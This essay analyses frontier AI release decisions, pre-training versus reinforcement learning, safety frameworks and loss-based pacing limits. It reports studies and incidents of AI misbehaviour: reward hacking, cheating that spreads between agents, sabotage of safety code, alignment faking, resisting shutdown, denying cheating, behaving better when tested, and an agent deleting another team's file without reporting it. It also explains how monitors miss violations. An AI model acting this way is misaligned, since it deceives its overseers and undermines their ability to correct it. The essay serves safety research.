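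At most nine weeks passed between the cancellation and the end of November, while outsiders estimate that the largest pre-training runs take three to four months. OpenAI could hardly have started a large new base model and finished its later training and testing in that time. GPT-6.2 Astra must therefore have used a base model that was already finished or well under way, and the work that made it acceptable was probably mostly post-training.

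That meant OpenAI lost much less by cancelling than it would have by abandoning a new base model. It had GPT-6 Astra on sale, could keep its base models and could try again within weeks. A company that has just used its best cluster for four months of pre-training has a stronger motive to find some acceptable way to release the result. Even so, OpenAI gave up a planned product in a close race, and it said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

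### Mythos Preview and the Fable models

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 but decided against a general release, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, the partners could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally strong tool.

Anthropic chose customers by who they were, which makes sense only if some of the others might misuse the model. The model was also expensive, but if cost had been the only problem, Anthropic could have sold access to anyone willing to pay, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

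For a while, the public had a clearly weaker model than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend line of earlier Claude models on the AECI, while Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later for general use, was about 1 point above it. At the old trend of 13.6 points a year, the difference equals roughly four months of progress.

Anthropic found a way to sell such a model in June, when it released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. If Fable 5 shares Mythos Preview's base model, as their equal loss suggests, Anthropic turned a restricted model into a general product in about two months, using only later training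 and safeguards.

The safeguards made the product weaker in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93 to 56 per cent when testers counted refusals as failures. That moved it from second place to 94th. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the safeguards sent some tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6 per cent on those sent to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0. If every task counted equally, Opus 4.8 must have handled about 15 per cent of them. A customer who pays for the largest model therefore sometimes gets the work of a smaller one, and public test scores can understate the underlying model's ability.

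Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next two versions. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic also rated the risk from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It released both models anyway, so its safety case for them relied on a less confident judgement than before.

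Serving cost became less of an obstacle over the same months. According to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens and Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, cost $40, compared with $125 for Mythos Preview in April. For a task that uses 200,000 output tokens, the price of the output thus fell from $25 with Mythos Preview to $8 with Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 also produces text up to 30 per cent faster than Fable 5.1. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so Anthropic's own costs may have fallen by less.

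Even with Fable priced at $40, Anthropic recommends the smaller Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, and presents Fable as a model for ambitious technical tasks. It also suggests that Fable can advise smaller models or delegate work to them. Mowshowitz finds little difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but prefers Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. So a large base model can be worth releasing even if it is too expensive to be the default, as long as a cheaper model handles the routine work.

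### The gap between released and internal models

Both companies have internal models that are better than anything they sell. On Anthropic's own index, the reported scores are 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for the company's best internal model in November. The table converts this gap, and the gaps in pre-training loss, into the time each company would take to improve by that much at its recent rate.

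| Measure | Best released model | Best internal model | Time at recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 186.3 | 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic's loss | 0.237 (Fable 5.2) | 0.225 | about 3 months |
| OpenAI's loss | 0.761 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.732 | about 2 months |

For the AECI, the shorter time assumes a gain of 42 points a year, the rate at which Anthropic's internal models improved from August to November. The longer time assumes METR's trend of 29 points a year. OpenAI's figure uses METR's steep line for 2026. If the time horizon of internal models also doubles every 3.6 months, two to three months correspond to tasks about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long.

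The gap between a company's best internal model and its best released model is largest just before a release and smallest just after one. Before Fable 5.2 went on sale, Anthropic's best released model by AECI was Opus 5.5, at 177.4. If the November internal model already existed, it was almost 9 points ahead at that time. Even without any safety concern, a company needs time to test a model and prepare to serve it, so a gap of two or three months is weak evidence that either company is deliberately holding back a much stronger product.

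A small gap in overall score can also hide a larger gap in one kind of work. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. The later Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't simply track general ability. A difference of a few points may therefore not mean much, but Model 2 led Mythos 5 by 12.5 points.

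Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work and left out many general skills. He also thinks the company could have judged it too dangerous to release, or worried that releasing it would help others speed up. If the first guess is right, investment in long tasks can produce models that were never meant to be products. A company can train an agent on its own code, tools and experiments, which would make the agent far more useful to the company than to an outside customer.

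Staff can also use models more heavily than subscribers. Parekh compares a 36-hour research run inside a company, which uses 31 million tokens, with a $200-a-month subscription, which allows about 3 million over the same period. The company's run would cost about $1,250 at list prices. Even with identical models, the company's researchers could therefore do about ten times as much work as a subscriber.

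Concern about the internal models became public on 24 November, after Axios reporter Madison Mills had spoken to more than two dozen sources about unease at the leading AI companies. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees of frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

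The sources are anonymous and Axios doesn't say how many employees share this view, so its report can't show what most staff think. The report is more credible because OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for deception two months earlier. However, the researcher's warning is about future models, and Axios notes that the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

According to Parekh, one option under debate was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent misuse by customers but do much less to protect against a deceptive agent, which may work inside the company on the code for the next model or on the systems that monitor it. Jain said that model development has to be safe inside the company as well as when a model reaches users.

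### Release rules in the safety frameworks

OpenAI's rules depend on what a model can do, however the company trained it. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also reduce the risks during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This explains why the company paused internal activities in August, weeks before GPT-6 Astra had any customers.

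OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The framework supports his argument because the people who can overrule the safety advice also answer for the company's revenue. The August pause and the September cancellation show that these leaders sometimes choose caution, but other leaders under more financial pressure could apply the same rules differently.

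Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tests each major model against the policy before release and publishes the results in a system card. Since February 2026, the policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic now relies more on Risk Reports, which also cover unreleased models such as Model 2. On paper, OpenAI's rule is firmer because it names a level of ability at which deployment must wait. Anthropic's approach leaves more to judgement but gives outsiders more information about models they can't use.

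Neither approach would have automatically settled whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's levels measure how much harm a model's abilities could cause, and GPT-6 Astra had already gone on sale with safeguards after reaching the highest cyber level. GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior in alignment tests stopped its release, but the published levels don't specify how much deception is too much. A rule based on abilities suits a powerful new base model better than an agent built for long tasks, which can become less acceptable to release without becoming much more dangerous on any ability test.

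### Do frequent updates get less scrutiny?

Training a new base model is rare and expensive, so it is a natural time for a full safety review. RL updates are cheaper and more frequent, and a company could be tempted to treat each one as minor. Suppose it repeats its full tests only when a model is at least 5 points better than the previous version. Three updates of 2 points each would not be fully tested, although together they gain 6 points. The company can avoid this by comparing each update with the last model it fully tested.

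Anthropic's October 2024 policy took a similar approach. It required a full assessment after a large enough increase in a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computation with better algorithms. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, even if no single change was large. Six months was a reasonable interval in 2024, but at the pace METR measured in November 2026, time horizons would more than triple in that time.

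Legal rules can leave a similar gap. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, depends on compute thresholds set by law. An efficient model, or an old one with a better harness, can gain dangerous abilities without crossing such a threshold. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports, however, that for models the law already covers, OpenAI must revise its safety reports when post-training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase its risk. OpenAI also commits to consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

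The best-known updates of 2026 were still scrutinized. Most of the improvement in Fable 5.1 came after pre-training, yet Anthropic published a system card with new tests and a less confident view of alignment risk. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although its version number suggested a minor update. But both were named versions of flagship models, which attract the most attention. Outsiders have much less evidence about changes to a harness, small updates to a model already on sale, or versions that only staff use.

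Internal versions are the most likely to go unchecked, because a long RL run produces many intermediate versions and staff may start using one well before anyone considers a release. OpenAI's blocking evaluation addresses this if the company repeats it for each version that staff use. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, the company published guidelines for an earlier check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, which OpenAI calls an aspiration.

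This check would give RL the scrutiny that companies have usually reserved for new models. Its value depends on how often they repeat it, because RL changes a model's behaviour throughout a run. For example, a document approved in the first week won't reveal if the model begins to deceive its graders in the sixth week.

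## Which route carries more alignment risk

Alignment risk is the danger that a model pursues something other than what its developers and users want. Kaplan argues that heavy RL is the riskier route because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including cheating. OpenAI is more worried that stronger base models will be harder to supervise. Experiments support Kaplan's account of how misbehaviour can start, but they don't show that a small base model with heavy RL is more dangerous than an equally capable model with a better base.

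### How a flawed reward spreads

A reward is a stand-in for what a company wants. If a grader gives 1 point when a program passes its tests, a model can earn the point by fixing the program. It may also be able to earn it by rewriting the tests or making the program stop early and report success, which researchers call reward hacking. RL strengthens both kinds of solution because the training algorithm uses only the score.

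How common the cheating becomes depends on how hard the company optimises and on how often the model could have succeeded honestly. Many RL recipes reward high scores but penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. The ideal end point of such training is

p_after(rollout) ∝ p_before(rollout) × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A rollout with reward 1 becomes e^(1/β) times as likely relative to one with reward 0, so a small β means strong optimisation.

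Suppose a model starts out cheating in 1 per cent of its rollouts on each of two tasks, and the grader never detects it. The model succeeds without cheating in 0.1 per cent of rollouts on the harder task and 20 per cent on the easier one.

| Boost to rewarded rollouts | Cheating on the hard task | Cheating on the easier task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no RL) | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 3% |
| 100 | 48% | 5% |
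| 1,000 | 83% | 5% |

Cheating stays fairly rare on both tasks after light RL. After heavy RL, the model usually cheats on the hard task, but on the easier one it still earns most of its reward from honest solutions. A better base model should therefore cheat less after the same RL, since fewer tasks are hard for it. That advantage shrinks if the model is also better at finding cheats. If the model had started out cheating in 5 per cent of rollouts on the easier task, training would have raised that share to almost 20 per cent.

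机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that strong optimisation can turn a single oversight in one of Anthropic's thousands of RL environments into misaligned behaviour. If 1 per cent of 3,000 environments were flawed, the model would train on 30 flawed environments, and thorough search in each would make even rare cheats likely to appear. A cheat that occurs on average once in 5,000 rollouts has an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

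A model trained in faulty environments may learn a general habit of score-seeking, in which it works out what the grader checks and supplies that instead of doing the task. This is more dangerous than learning one trick for each faulty environment and using it nowhere else, which would do limited damage.

### Experiments on reward errors

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL on environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could exploit.

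The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that no training environment had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious characters and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts so that cheating would be harder to detect.

After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Changing the instructions during RL worked much better. When the model was told in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The harm therefore came mostly from what the model learned about itself by breaking a rule, and much less from learning how to cheat.

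This is strong evidence that reward errors can cause broad misalignment. It is little help in estimating how often they do, because the team chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the cheats in advance. The team also didn't compare weak and strong base models.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) produced a similar effect without RL by training several models on more than a thousand written examples of harmless cheating, such as filling an answer with the keywords a grader counts. The models then cheated in new settings. GPT-4.1, the strongest of them, also gave dangerous advice in unrelated conversations and tried to avoid being shut down. So a model can also learn to misbehave from ordinary training text. RL is a special concern because it finds and repeats examples of cheating without anyone having to write them.

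GPT-4.1's result also complicates the case for better base models, because a stronger model may generalise further from bad training as well as good.

Models that companies have already released cheat too. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, where it could usually see the scoring code. o3 had almost the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o, so a better base model probably did not cause the cheating. But GPT-4o was much less capable at such tasks, and a model has to make some progress on a task before it can exploit the scoring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on cyber tests of five frontier models by Britain's AI Security Institute. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked. Cheating is therefore not limited to one company's models, though neither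 result shows which part of training caused it.

Cheating can also spread between agents after training has ended. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions while working on problems. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

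The effect carried over to other work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not seen one. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Vaid changed what the agents saw, not their weights, so the experiments can't show whether RL or pre-training made the models so ready to copy cheating. They do show that an average cheating rate can be misleading. A model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team once one member has started, and companies increasingly use teams of agents for long tasks.

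### Anthropic's four-model comparison

Kaplan also offers evidence about base models. Anthropic put four Claude models through later training together, then ran an automated alignment audit on each. In such audits, one AI model typically plays the users and simulates the tools, and another scores the transcripts. 机器之心 reports the scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better.

| Model, from smallest base model to largest | Misaligned behaviour | Change from the model above |
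|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 | −0.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 | −0.12 |

The score falls by 16 per cent from Haiku to Fable. If the base model made no difference, the four scores would fall in this exact order by chance one time in 24. That is suggestive, but four models is a very small sample, and without margins of error we can't tell whether a gap of 0.09 is more than noise.

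Kaplan thinks this is because a more capable base model generalises better from alignment training. Developers can train a model on honest reports about tasks such as coding and office work, but they can't cover every situation in which it might lie. A model that has learned why those reports were good should behave better in situations nobody anticipated. Kaplan says Anthropic has seen this repeatedly over several generations of Claude, though he calls the four scores preliminary evidence.

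Other explanations fit the same four numbers. A weaker model solves fewer tasks honestly, so cheats make up more of what RL rewards, as in the example of the hard task. In that case, Anthropic could improve Haiku by giving it easier tasks or better graders, without a larger base model. Or Anthropic may have distilled the smaller models from a larger one, as a commenter on Lifland's thread suggested, and Haiku's worse score might reflect imperfect copying.

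The comparison also can't show that heavy RL is dangerous, because Anthropic didn't deliberately vary the amount of RL. At most it shows that larger base models turn out better after similar later training. To conclude that a company should prefer a large base model with little RL to a small one with a lot, we also need to know how much harm the extra RL does.

### Why test awareness matters

Fable 5.2 had the best (lowest) score, but it was also the most likely of the four models to notice that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its score will be lower than its normal behaviour would produce.

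Fable's lead over Opus 5.5 would disappear if recognising a test had even a fairly small effect on its score. Suppose Fable recognised 40 per cent of the test scenarios and scored 0.3 points lower in those than in the rest. If it scored 2.79 in the scenarios it took to be real, the same as Opus's overall score, its average would be 2.67. For its true score to be as bad as Haiku's, the gap would have to be much larger, about 1.3 points.

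peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in one test. The task was a trap that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of rollouts. When peralice added a line at the top of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line moved Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 per cent.

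Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. Fable 5.2 had mostly stopped falling for recognisable traps, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it compares the same two models as the last step in Kaplan's table, and it suggests that Fable's better score in that table may come partly or wholly from recognising that it was being audited.

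The larger step, from Sonnet to Opus, doesn't involve Fable and makes up 60 per cent of the total fall. It is the better evidence for Kaplan, unless Opus also recognised many more tests than Sonnet did. But without Fable there are only three models, and they would be in the right order by chance one time in six.

A single misalignment score also leaves out other ways a model can be unsafe, such as helping people who want to misuse it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. But it also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards.

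### What a stronger base model adds

Pachocki also sees RL as potentially risky. According to 机器之心, one reason he tracks loss is that a company can measure it before the RL stage begins. Another is that loss may give early warning of abilities that no test has yet revealed.

Pre-training does not target specific skills, so a model can gain a dangerous skill that nobody set out to teach as its loss falls. With RL, testers at least know which tasks the model practised and can test for related dangers first. This difference is only partial, because practice in finding bugs also makes a model better at attacking software, and the experiments on reward errors show that RL can have effects far from its training tasks.

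As base models improve, the reasoning they write out tends to show less of how they reach their answers, so the people supervising them have to rely more on what the models do.

Better prediction should also help a model recognise when it is being tested. Pre-training teaches a network to infer where a text came from, because a forum post continues differently from a legal contract. That skill can help it notice that a company's emails look invented or that a password is too easy to find. The loss of Anthropic's models fell between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the two models whose reactions to the benchmark notice differed so much.

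Anthropic also changed the later training between those models, and RL could make a model better at recognizing tests because it gives the model practice in thousands of artificial environments. Test awareness is a problem for anyone measuring alignment, but it isn't clear that better pre-training alone causes it.

### Can monitors keep up?

Kaplan accepts that stronger base models may be harder to supervise. According to 机器之心, he replies that companies can also build their monitoring models from better base models. On balance, he thinks it would be more dangerous to limit pre-training but not RL.

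The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. Kaplan's four scores concern how much a model misbehaves, while OpenAI's worry is about how much of the misbehaviour people would notice. A simple formula connects them:

undetected violations = tasks × violation rate × share that monitors miss

Suppose an older agent commits 100 violations in 100,000 tasks and its monitor misses 5 per cent of them, so 5 go unnoticed. A newer agent commits 50 in the same number of tasks, but they are harder to recognise and the monitor misses 20 per cent, so 10 go unnoticed. An audit would show the newer agent with half the violation rate, even though the company would have twice as many undetected violations. If a better monitor brought the missed share back to 5 per cent, that number would fall to between 2 and 3.

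Kaplan's reply works if monitors improve about as fast as the agents they watch. That is quite plausible for violations that leave clear traces, such as deleting a test or using a password without permission, because the monitor can check the command record. It is less certain for choices that could have an innocent explanation, such as a research agent reporting only the experiments that worked. A monitor trained in the same faulty environments as the agent might have learned to accept the same cheats.

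Detecting a violation isn't always enough either. In Vaid's experiments, 34 per cent of agents cheated when they could still see a teammate's cheat, even though an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company that catches a violation may also need to remove it from the record that other agents read.

### Cheating rates across companies

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, providing a comparison that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ran. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

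| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

At first sight, the table seems to support Kaplan. The model with the lowest rate is built on a very strong base model, and Flash is Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models.

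But GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash also differ in their training text, RL environments, graders, safety training and model generation, so comparing them can't show how much each cause contributed to the gap of 62 percentage points. If OpenAI repaired its environments more carefully, that alone could explain the gap.

Comparisons between models from the same company are more useful. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. If Google named them in order of atomic weight, Hydrogen is the smaller model, which would fit Kaplan's pattern. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two models, also cheated more often than GPT-6.2 Astra, but the difference was three runs in 1,000 and could easily be chance.

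The change between generations at Google was larger than the gap between Neon and Hydrogen. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than three times as often as Hydrogen. If both are small models, size can't explain much of that difference, but a better base model or better later training could.

OpenAI's recent history suggests that later training matters a great deal. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which is hard to explain if how well a finished model behaves depends mostly on the quality of its base model. But OpenAI may have had a better base model ready, and its internal tests measured different behaviour from Gray Swan's tests.

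The rates also depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 per cent, about the same as Fable 5.2. The rates also include behaviour other than score-seeking. In one case Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. That could be due to carelessness rather than a faulty reward.

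Test awareness is also a problem here. Fable 5.2 seems to avoid recognisable traps, so its rate in ordinary work could be higher than 4.1 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's very low rate also needs to be checked for test awareness before anyone treats it as a measure of honesty.

### Separating the two causes

The claim that reward errors can produce broad misbehaviour has the best support, because MacDiarmid and colleagues produced such misbehaviour in a controlled experiment and then greatly reduced it by changing one instruction. A company therefore takes on more risk when it increases RL without improving its graders. But RL with reliable graders and good safety training can also make a model more honest, and GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate may be an example.

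The evidence that better base models turn out better aligned is much weaker, since it consists mainly of Anthropic's four scores and a few pairs of models from Gray Swan. The concern that better base models are harder to supervise and test is reasonably well supported, but nobody has shown that this difficulty outweighs the possible benefit. For now, reward quality looks like a better guide to risk than base model size or the amount of RL.

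A better experiment would vary the base model and the RL independently. Researchers could take three base models with different losses from the same pre-training recipe and train each one in two sets of environments, one with its natural flaws and one that engineers had carefully repaired. If they repeated every run three times and saved the model at four points along the way, 18 runs would yield 72 models to test. They could then fit

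M = a + b(L − L₀) + c log(C/C₀) + d(L − L₀) log(C/C₀)

M is the rate of misbehaviour, L is the pre-training loss, C is the RL compute, and L₀ and C₀ are reference values. A positive b would mean that weaker base models misbehave more, and a positive c would mean that more RL increases misbehaviour. A positive d would mean that RL increases misbehaviour more in weaker base models, which is the combination Kaplan fears. Fitting the formula separately to results from the flawed and the repaired environments would show how much of c comes from bad rewards.

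The researchers should also compare models of equal ability, such as a weak base model with heavy RL and a strong one with light RL, because companies face that choice. They would need to test each model both with and without telling it that it is being tested, and count the violations that a monitor missed. Shen and colleagues tried 36 combinations of pre-training and RL in chess, which shows that the basic design is practical with small networks. But small networks can't do a day's programming work and may not recognise tests, so results from them might not carry over to frontier models.

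Anthropic could run a partial check at full size by comparing two models it already has, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Their loss is almost the same, so most of the difference between them probably comes from later training. If Fable 5.1 did clearly worse on the same alignment audit while recognising the tests about as often, that would support the claim that further RL adds risk. A better score would suggest that Anthropic can increase RL without making its models less aligned.

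## Setting shared limits when companies advance by different routes

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that frontier companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, a policy they call pacing. To slow down together, companies need to agree on what to measure, and any choice will affect them differently because they advance by different routes. A limit on base models does not restrict reinforcement learning, and a limit on training compute is easiest for the most efficient developer to meet.

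### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures as a first step towards a rule for the whole industry. It would work roughly like this:

1. Each developer measures the loss of its base models in a way that others can compare.
2. Developers agree on a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements".
3. They also agree on a concrete safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's chain of thought.
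4. No developer goes past the limit until researchers have reached the milestone.
5. Developers then agree on a stricter limit and a new milestone.

A stronger base model has a lower loss, so the limit is a value that no company may go below. Pachocki did not name one, but he expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test code. He says he doesn't know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. He also expects alignment audits to become less reliable and models to get better at recognising tests. He therefore wants shared rules for testing such models to be in place by the time anyone, including a company's own staff, first uses them.

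There isn't much time to agree on a limit at 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model is at 0.732, and at the pace Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, the company would reach 0.70 around February 2027.

Pachocki chose loss because it can give early warning before RL begins, sums up broad ability in one number, and doesn't become less useful over time as benchmarks do. He adds that it works no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks loss is a better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

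According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself names four problems: losses are hard to compare between companies, a loss value isn't tied to any specific danger, pre-training loss doesn't measure later progress, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Without knowing that minimum, it is hard to say how big a step a limit would prevent. If the minimum on OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.732 to 0.70 achieves about a quarter of the remaining possible reduction. If the minimum is close to zero, the same step achieves about 4 per cent.

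### Comparing losses fairly

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, published on the day of the proposal, David Manheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. That lowers its loss per token, so its models would look much closer to any fixed limit. If each company used its own test and tokenizer, a limit of 0.70 would have banned Claude 1 in 2023.

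Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers is easy. Manheim's complaint was partly that it is unfair for a company proposing a common rule in good faith to leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

Companies could correct for the tokenizer by reporting loss per byte, as Magic does. Choosing the test text is harder. If the test contained only code, a company that specializes in coding would reach the limit sooner than one whose model predicts general text equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The test set would have to stay secret, and companies would have to let someone run it on unreleased models.

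Even a perfect comparison of losses can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, so its top guess is always right and its loss is 0.511. Another gives 0.95 to nine correct tokens out of ten and 0.01 to the tenth. Its loss is slightly lower, at 0.507, although its top guess is wrong a tenth of the time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result: if a compact model of the usual type predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but makes mistakes. Such cases matter less on a large and varied test set, which is a reason not to base a limit on a small one.

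### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which 机器之心 summarises.

Loss does not measure what RL adds. A limit blocking models with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have stopped GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed o3, the stronger model, at 0.902. Pachocki concedes the general point, and his "other measurements" could cover it. But they would have to identify every model like o3, so the loss limit would be only one part of the rule.

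Companies could also make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing that customers pay for. They normally lower the loss at the end of pre-training by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. A company could change that schedule, or train the model for a goal other than predicting the next token, without weakening the model after RL. To get a worse score on an index of finished abilities, it would have to weaken its product or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

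Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z. More subtly, a company could train a model to put 3 per cent of its probability on a meaningless token at every position. That would raise the loss by −ln 0.97, or about 0.03, so a model at 0.68 would score 0.71 and appear to meet a lower limit of 0.70. The company could then block the token whenever it used the model.

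An auditor who read the training code would catch that trick. Larsen and colleagues also suggest that auditors briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They are less sure what should count as cheating if a company has a plausible reason to predict several tokens at once or use an unusual tokenizer. Manheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, provided nobody is deliberately sabotaging the score on a particular test set. A binding limit gives companies a reason to do that, so Kaplan's objection is strong unless auditors can see how each model was made.

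Kaplan's third objection is that a loss limit would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier RL. They might even move next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

The scaling formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* shows how strong this incentive could be. A network a quarter the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla would reach the same loss with about 3.7 times as much text and slightly less training compute. Each RL token would then take a quarter as much compute. A company at the limit could keep improving its pre-training, use the gains to shrink the network, and put the saved compute into RL. A shortage of good text would slow this down but wouldn't remove the incentive.

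It is less clear that the result would be more dangerous. Flawed rewards can make a model broadly misaligned, but nobody has compared equally capable models with different mixtures of pre-training and RL.

### The case for an imperfect limit

Mowshowitz accepts that loss captures at most half of progress and is hard to compare between companies, but he still finds it highly useful. He mainly wants to track, at first, how each company's loss changes over time within one family of models, so he wants every developer to publish its figures even if nobody can compare them yet.

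Companies could turn this into a limit without agreeing on a tokenizer or test set. Each could promise, for example, not to lower its loss more than 5 per cent below that of its best internal model of November 2026. OpenAI would have to stop at about 0.695 and Anthropic at about 0.214. But this rule would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when they signed. It would also treat companies unequally if one company's test text was harder to improve on.

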